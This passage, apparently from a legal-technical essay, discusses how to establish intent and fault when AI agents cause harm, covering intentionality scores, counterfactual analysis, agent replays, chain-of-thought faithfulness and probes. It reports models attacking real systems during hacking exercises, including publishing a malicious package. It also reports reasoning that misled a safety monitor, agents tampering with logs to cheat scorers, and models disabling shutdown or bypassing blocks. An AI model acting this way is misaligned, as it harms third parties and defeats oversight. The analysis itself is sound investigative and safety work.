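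People do not always fully attribute intent to an AI. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports a weaker effect for ironic remarks from an AI. Much of this research concerns conversation, and a juror may react differently to a list of commands. But a coding agent's log usually contains a lot of first-person English, such as the PocketOS agent's statement that it had "guessed". A court could reduce the influence of this language by having an expert describe the commands and their results before anyone reads the agent's commentary.

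Ascribing too much to an AI agent can also do harm before any lawsuit. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that people who credit AI systems with mental states may rely on them too much. A manager who thinks an agent understands "production" as an engineer would is likely to give it broader permissions than she should.

### A score for intentional capacity

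Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to replace such impressions with a score. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, using planning problems, tasks with tools and deliberate interruptions. The overall score is the plain average:

score = (purpose + foresight + volition + temporal commitment + coherence) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 begin at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 begins at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level, and think developers should generally keep systems at levels that suit their setting, such as 1 or 2. In their example, an assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, so a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

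Averaging hides the dimension that matters most to blame. Here are two imaginary systems with the same score:

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping to a stable objective | 4 | 3 |
| Foresight | Anticipating consequences | 1 | 4 |
| Volition | Starting actions that nobody requested | 4 | 3 |
| Temporal commitment | Sticking to a plan through interruptions | 4 | 3 |
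| Coherence | Choosing means that fit the goal | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **3.2** | **3.2** |

Both systems are at level 3. Suppose each deletes a volume and destroys the only backups. System B probably foresaw the loss, but System A probably did not. For a human engineer, this difference could separate knowledge from negligence under the Model Penal Code. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the upper levels as "foresightful", a description that does not fit System A.

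They partly address this by matching safeguards to individual dimensions. For example, if a system is persistent but has little foresight, they would limit how long it can run by itself. A developer would therefore do better to publish all five ratings than the average. But they also suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. That would lower its score, but might also make it more likely to delete a live database by accident.

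The test is still an unvalidated proposal, as Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge. They have not established that different raters would agree. If ratings are whole numbers, a one-point disagreement on one dimension can raise a system's score from 2.8 to 3.0, which puts it at a higher level. A system might also behave differently in the test than in use.

Even a validated score would describe only an agent's general capacity, so the PocketOS agent would get the same score whether it deleted the volume by mistake or on purpose. The score could help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but an investigator needs a method that starts from the specific act.

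### How far a car's choices favoured a collision

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for measuring how strongly an agent's choices favoured an outcome that has already happened. Like Tschantz and colleagues' audit for purpose, the method compares the agent's behaviour with the best possible plan, but it also uses the worst plan and gives a number instead of a pass or fail.

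Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They model the street as a Markov decision process with about 120,000 states, which record the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed and the condition of the road. Model-checking software then computes three probabilities of a collision from each state: the highest that any driver could produce, the lowest, and the one that this car's program produces. Two measures follow:

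agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (car's − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose at some moment the most dangerous driver would make a collision 90% likely, the safest would make it 10% likely, and the car's program makes it 70% likely. The agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. To judge a whole drive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence. They leave unrealistic drivers out of the comparison, such as one who stops when nobody is within 15 metres.

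They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the average agency is at least 0.5. In the crash they analysed, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was only 0.18, so they had too little evidence to decide. The agency was low because a parked truck had blocked the view and the road was slippery, so even a very good driver could have done little.

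To solve this, they varied the circumstances. They kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same but changed how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. After 20 variations, which took about five minutes to generate and analyse, the quotient had risen to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, so they concluded that the car showed evidence of intending the collision.

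They then compared three cars in the same scenario. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, which develops the method further, explains how Cano Córdoba had designed them:

| Design of the car | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

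The results match the designs, and the car that ignores the pedestrian scores in the middle, where the thesis expects recklessness and negligence to appear. But the demonstration covers only three hand-made cars, and nobody has compared the scores with people's judgements. The thresholds are also arbitrary, as the thesis acknowledges. If a court had required an agency score of 0.6, the first car's 21 scenarios would have been inconclusive.

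The method also ignores what the agent believed. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, so the car speeds only in slow zones, and this counts as evidence that it speeds intentionally. The thesis defends this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That is a reasonable basis for making the manufacturer pay but a poor one for punishment, because the car was trying to obey the limit.

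These thresholds can also count a side effect as intended. When the hypothetical agent deletes a volume to finish its task a day earlier, they imply that it intended to lose the backups, although by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test it did not. Deleting makes the loss certain and asking a human prevents it, so the agency and the quotient are both 1. An analyst could expose the difference by adding a scenario in which the human answers at once, because the agent would then ask and its quotient would fall to 0. But somebody has to think of that variation, since changing the weather or the road would not reveal the difference.

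### Asking a program "what if?"

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes soid, a tool that lets an investigator ask questions about a decision program's behaviour. Soid first follows the paths the program could take from a logged situation and translates them into logic. It then passes the question to a solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The investigator can ask whether the program *might* have acted differently within a range of conditions, or whether it *would* have done so under all of them. The answer covers every case in the range, unlike a set of test drives.

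In their case study, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way. Another car is signalling a right turn but goes straight on, and the two collide. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car with different rewards, and all three drove into the junction. Two questions were enough to tell them apart:

| What training rewarded | Could a different signal have kept it still? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
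|---|---|---|
| Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashes | Yes | No |
| Speed only | No | No |
| Mainly crashes | No | Yes |

The first car relied on the signal, the second would have gone regardless, and the third would have given up its own right of way to lure the other car into its path. Most questions took under 20 seconds to answer, but those that let the other car's position vary over a range took about 140 to 280 seconds.

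These answers prove what the program would do. The investigator has to infer its purpose from them, and that inference depends on having considered every likely explanation. Suppose a programmer had accidentally reversed the rule for who goes first. That car would enter whenever it should wait, whatever the other car signalled, and wait whenever it should go. Its program would produce the same two answers as that of the car trained to crash. More questions could distinguish the two cars, for example about junctions where waiting makes a crash less likely, but the investigator would only know to ask them if they suspected the bug.

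Judson and colleagues also show that the fault may lie outside the model. In their second case, a program that estimates health risks from body mass index is designed for kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so it wrongly classes some patients as low risk. The model is correct, so examining it alone would not reveal the fault. Their tool analyses the whole program, including the unit error. In about four seconds, it found that the program would have rated one such patient high-risk at some other weight.

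### Replaying a language-model agent

Neither method transfers directly to an agent like the one at PocketOS. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume a program that always takes the same action in the same state and remembers nothing. A coding agent's next command depends on its whole transcript, including every file it has read. If it chose among 20 commands at each of ten steps, there would be about ten trillion possible sequences. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models, but only in small modelled worlds, with no memory between steps and with fixed random seeds. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) still covers only policies without memory or randomness.

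Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks, which underlie these agents, for future work, and their tool assumes a deterministic program. Faster solvers would not remove every difficulty. The investigator could vary the turn signal because it was a variable in the car's program, but a language model has no variable for "this volume holds live data", and no numerical range covers all the sentences from which it might have learned this. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, suggest asking about high-level features of an action instead of its exact words. At PocketOS, an investigator would ask whether the agent would still have destroyed data, using any command.

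The practical alternative is to run the agent many times and count what it does, but its behaviour varies between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times per model, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools the models used and 0.69 for the inputs they gave them. For vague requests, the similarity of the inputs fell to 0.52.

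Yagubyan found that differences in these details did not predict failure, because many were only in wording. For a deletion, though, the important detail is which volume to delete.

A model's replays can differ even when the randomness is removed from its word choice. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to how providers run their servers, such as processing requests in batches. Over three runs at the most predictable setting, one model got the same result each time on 93% of database tasks and two others on 78% to 79%. In real use the surroundings also vary, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) observes that small differences in a tool's output can change the steps an agent takes.

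An investigator therefore needs many replays and a working copy of the systems around the agent. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which concerns agents that manage networks, explains that working out what would have happened under a different instruction requires predicting both the agent's decision and the environment's response to it.

Suppose PocketOS reran its job 100 times in a perfect copy of the environment and the agent deleted the volume in seven of them. The true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 14%. Since an agent could either make deletion certain or rule it out, the agency is 1 and the intention quotient equals the deletion rate, about 0.07. Under Cano Córdoba and colleagues' thresholds, that would be evidence *against* intention. But a person who rarely loses his temper can still hit someone on purpose. Likewise, when an agent's choices are partly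 random, the quotient measures its general tendency and doesn't show whether the run that caused the harm was deliberate.

Good behaviour in a single run can be misleading. Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts from incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. One model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most of the reruns it continued the attack, so Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been luck.

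Anthropic also edited the evidence its models saw and reran them, which comes closer to testing what they would have done if they had believed something different. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation while attacking real systems. If it thought the attack was acceptable because of that belief, evidence against the belief should have made it attack less often. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

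The Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence than the Opus 4.7 result. The maze tests by Okcu and colleagues showed that one inserted sentence can be enough to redirect a model, so Opus 4.7 may simply have followed its edited transcript. That explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because it kept attacking despite the edits. Both results concern the models' tendencies and are not evidence that anyone at Anthropic wanted the attacks.

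Replays are also tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in a real job. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to what they would do to a real company, which Anthropic could not safely test.

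## Evidence from stated reasoning, internal states and records

Rerunning an agent measures what it tends to do, but a court usually has to judge one run. An investigator can read what the model wrote during that run, examine the activity inside the model, and collect the records people kept. The writing and internal activity are evidence about the agent, while most of the records are evidence about the companies that built and deployed it.

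### What a model writes while it works

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action. A chain of thought is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent wrote for Crane afterwards, because the model writes it before acting and can use it to choose the action. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

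Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let a model score without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The absence of a motive from an agent's log is therefore weak evidence that the agent had none.

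Both models are old now, and results vary a good deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though that work tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, but an agent that breaks into a company over a thousand steps has to keep its plan somewhere, and much of it will be in the text. A log is therefore likely to be more reliable evidence of what an agent planned to do than of why it thought the plan was acceptable.

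Models sometimes write reasoning that they don't need to reach their answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that researchers can detect this by asking for the answer without the reasoning, or by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the reasoning. That review also credits larger models with higher faithfulness, whereas *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports more doubt about larger ones. Because the reviews differ on this point, an expert witness would also have to know the experiments behind them.

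*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a test that suits legal questions better. The investigator identifies the facts presented as decisive in the reasoning, changes them and runs the model again. Suppose the PocketOS agent had written that deleting the volume was safe because it held only staging data. The investigator would label the volume "production" and see whether the agent still deleted it. If it did, the stated reason did not cause the deletion.

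An investigator who has only the messages the user saw may be missing the more reliable text. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models.

### What Anthropic examined

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins is one of the most detailed attempts to work out what an agent believed while it was doing harm. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a batch, and a fourth incident was found in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious.

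All four incidents happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Anthropic's staff studied three of the incidents in depth. They read the model's chains of thought, interrupted the transcripts to ask it questions, examined its internal activity, and reran it on edited transcripts. Anthropic trusts the chains of thought and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But unlike the edited reruns, those methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

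Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

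In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. The model read that one of the company's users regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to register that name and publish malicious code under it. It took well over a thousand actions to try to get an account, including searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

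Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the real internet by showing separate copies of it the outputs from the run one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not consider whether the evidence was real.

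This shows that the model could read the evidence correctly. But the comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies did not see the preceding context and researchers asked them directly whether the output was real. The original model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. A human tester told the same thing by her employer would also have explained away some odd signs, though perhaps she would not have continued for a thousand steps, as the model did.

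It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the model's answers to follow-up questions. Soon after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%.

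The edited reruns are the best evidence that the model's stated belief in a simulation did not explain the upload, by the test in *Position*. Adding clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without these signs.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. By "recklessness" it means a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, which is broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s conscious disregard of a risk. One passage of the model's reasoning, at action 81, comes close to the legal meaning. The model wrote that PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet and that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that everything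 was simulated. If a human engineer had written that in a notebook and gone ahead, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of recklessness.

A less blameworthy explanation is that the model may largely have been continuing what it was already doing. When researchers reminded the model immediately before an action which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A person who just continues what they were doing has not necessarily weighed a risk and accepted it.

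Claude Opus 4.7's incident looks more like negligence. When asked at various points, it said its target was a real company 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. In reruns, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not cover this. The concession is weak evidence of what the model had believed earlier, since a pointed question can produce the answer it suggests.

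### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

A false belief in an agent's chain of thought can also make monitoring software less likely to flag the agent's actions. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that checks past actions for sabotage and unusual recklessness. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classed the activity as permitted based on the chain of thought's references to a simulation. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

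Removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees does not always help, though. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. The commands alone looked like an ordinary exercise. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raises an alarm. For access decisions, it should never accept an agent's explanation as an excuse for an action that the task does not allow.

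### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for beliefs and aims that a model does not write down. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat.

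Those figures are less useful in practice than they look. If deception is rare, most alarms will be false, as with Copty and colleagues' monitor, so a flagged response would be a reason to investigate but far from proof. The researchers also had to decide which test responses were deceptive before they could measure anything, and in a real dispute that is what the parties disagree about.

Goals are harder to detect than single lies. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams identified the objective using the model's internal activity, unusual prompts and the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. An outside expert in a lawsuit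 would often have no more access than the fourth team.

Anthropic used two tools to examine the model's internal activity in the Mythos 5 incident. The first, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a paragraph of English. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, this tool found a signal that the surroundings were real. The second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. Words of doubt such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and at 8.2% in a matched control, so most of that signal also appeared in the control.

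The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate description can be ambiguous. In some answers, the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the tool described it as building a justification for continuing. That description might reveal a hidden motive, or it might only describe the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

None of this is evidence about what a person intended. But if a company installs a probe and its staff ignore the alarms, the record of those alarms is good evidence against the company.

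### Why Anthropic found no concealment

Anthropic reports that its models never tried to hide evidence of their actions. The transcripts contain both the attacks and the plans for them, and the company found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the exercises. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried to quit. A configuration error stopped the quit command from working, and the model tried to quit seven more times.

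This finding concerns conduct and doesn't establish whether Mythos 5 held back doubts. The private-note result suggests that the model was more guarded when it expected people to read its answers, and the internal signals are weak evidence of the same thing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Courts often treat an attempt to alter evidence as a sign of a guilty mind. For these agents, tampering with logs may have been just another way to raise a score, but the attempt shows that they had represented the scorer as something to get past.

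Investigators can also test for concealment directly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI misbehaviour, describes a coding task given to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Existing errors blocked the model from submitting its work, and in 13% of runs it violated its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. The investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If the model were trying to hide its cheating, it should have preferred a narrow review after bypassing the block, but it never showed that preference. According to the post, the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

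The same post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had an innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once their instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The post classes a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. Mythos 5's behaviour falls between the two, because it considered the risk and reasoned it away. This middle category is more useful to criminal lawyers than to engineers, because it includes recklessness.

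### What the records show about people

The instructions in the four incidents are good evidence that the humans wanted a contained exercise, but they set no limits on which systems the models could attack. The network settings show that somebody made a mistake. Similarly, the token at PocketOS proves what the agent could do and who made that possible, but not that Crane foresaw a deletion.

If no person knew what an agent was doing, the log of its commands is evidence about the agent. Once someone reads the log, it also becomes evidence of what that person knew, so investigators need a record of who opened it and when.

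Pre-release test results are often the best evidence of what a developer knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had already described both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' behaviour. In one earlier test, a model had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave it no warning of anything as severe as the incidents. A victim's lawyer could therefore argue that the company knew its models sometimes took reckless steps, but would struggle to show that the company was practically certain a break-in would happen.

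Anthropic also disclosed that it had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The company doubted the quality of these tasks and had some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

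That record shows that the developer wanted a usable product, saw a small warning and judged it to be noise. A court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested further, but on this account it could not find that anyone wanted a model that attacks strangers. The record gives no evidence of what Mythos 5 was trying to do when it uploaded the package.

Such evidence exists only because Anthropic ran the tests and published the results. A developer that tests less will have fewer damaging records. Courts can partly correct for this with the rules on wilful blindness and missing records, but they would still be comparing a company that disclosed its findings with one that did not.

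### A company judging its own product

Anthropic chose which incidents to study in depth, wrote the questions and built the tools. It relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, which is sensible because a classifier error should affect both sides of a comparison.

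Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behave better. The cause could be better training, or newer models could be better at noticing that they are in a test. Anthropic's simulations do not settle this, since its newer models did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake.

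Much of the assessment still goes against the company's interest, including the retraction of its July account and the admission about training. Those parts deserve more weight than the reassuring ones. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its interpretation. Without Anthropic's search, the intrusions might have gone undiscovered. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

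Outside investigators can correct for some of the bias if the company gives them enough access. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and employees may share confidential information. Other reviews were more restricted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days in total at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

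Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned a different subject. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. A judge can address that concern by ordering a company to show documents to the other side in confidence, but a nonprofit has no such power. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth.

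### Who holds the records

In an ordinary dispute, the person the law treats as the actor may hold very little of the evidence. After the Ninth Circuit ruled that a shopper accesses Amazon when Perplexity's Assistant acts for her, HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, pointed out that the record is split. The shopper may have her request and the session history, while Perplexity's servers may hold the instructions they sent to her browser.

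Under the federal rules, a party to a lawsuit must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to obtain the documents or only a practical ability to get them. A user who can export her chat history probably controls it under either test. She may not control the provider's internal logs, and if the provider is not a party, the other side will usually need a subpoena to get them. Even with a subpoena, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents the providers it covers from giving the contents of communications to civil litigants without consent.

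The evidence may also be deleted. A user who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve the evidence she controls, but this does not suspend the provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A company whose agent is involved in a dispute between other parties has no such duty until a court or a subpoena imposes one, so the parties should immediately ask it to preserve the logs.

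Investigators need even more to rerun an agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum, and warns that live outside services may be impossible to reproduce. Investigators also need the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn before the case comes to trial.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (the Act's term for developers) and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. EU legislators have moved to postpone these duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

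The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants or set the price of health insurance, but it would not normally include a coding agent like the one at PocketOS or a bakery's purchasing agent. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but not a chain of thought or a purpose for each action. A company could therefore comply fully without recording why its agent did something.

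Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Before reporting, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps keep a rerun possible. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the article and its draft guidance set out what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate.

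### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

American courts exclude most statements made outside court as hearsay, but the rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay. By the same reasoning, an agent's log is not hearsay, even if it contains a sentence like "I guessed". The party offering the log still has to show that it is authentic, typically with evidence that the system produces accurate results. Accuracy is easy to show for a list of commands but much harder to show for an agent's account of its own motives.

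In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and a person would have to be an expert to give the same evidence. The evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

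A plain log of commands would probably fall outside the proposed rule, because it records events and contains no opinion. An autoencoder's description of what a model was thinking and an AI classifier's finding that a transcript shows recklessness would both fall within it. Calling an expert would not avoid the problem, since the expert's methods must meet the existing standard. Judges applying that standard commonly ask for a known error rate, which is hard to supply when nobody can independently establish what the model believed.

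### Matching the evidence to the decision

Someone who grants access has to decide before the agent acts, usually in a fraction of a second. Courts decide months later and can use evidence that takes too long to gather for an access decision. Courts also need different evidence to connect an act to a company than to find the company at fault.

| Evidence | Granting access | Attributing an act | Finding fault |
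|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written during the run | A stated plan to break a rule is a reason to refuse; a good excuse is no reason to allow | Can link a step to the task the user set | Suggests what the agent had noticed; counts against a person only if someone read it or had a duty to |
| Explanation written afterwards | No use | Very little use | A lead to check against the log |
| Internal states | A possible extra alarm, with many false ones | No use | Weak evidence about the agent; ignored alarms are strong evidence about the company |
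| Instructions and configuration | Define the task that an action must fit | Show who set the task and for whom the agent acted | Show what people wanted and which limits they left out |
| Permissions and credentials | Set the outer limit of what the agent can do | Show who gave the agent its access and may support apparent authority | Show what the deployer made possible, but not what it foresaw |
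| Log of commands and results | Helps to spot a run that has left its task | The best evidence of what the software did and when | Shows recklessness if staff saw the danger and let the run continue |
| Tests and incident reports from before the act | Help to decide how much access a model should have | Little use | Often the best evidence of what the developer or deployer knew |
| Reruns under changed conditions | Help to set limits in advance | Little use | Show the agent's tendencies and whether a safeguard would have worked |
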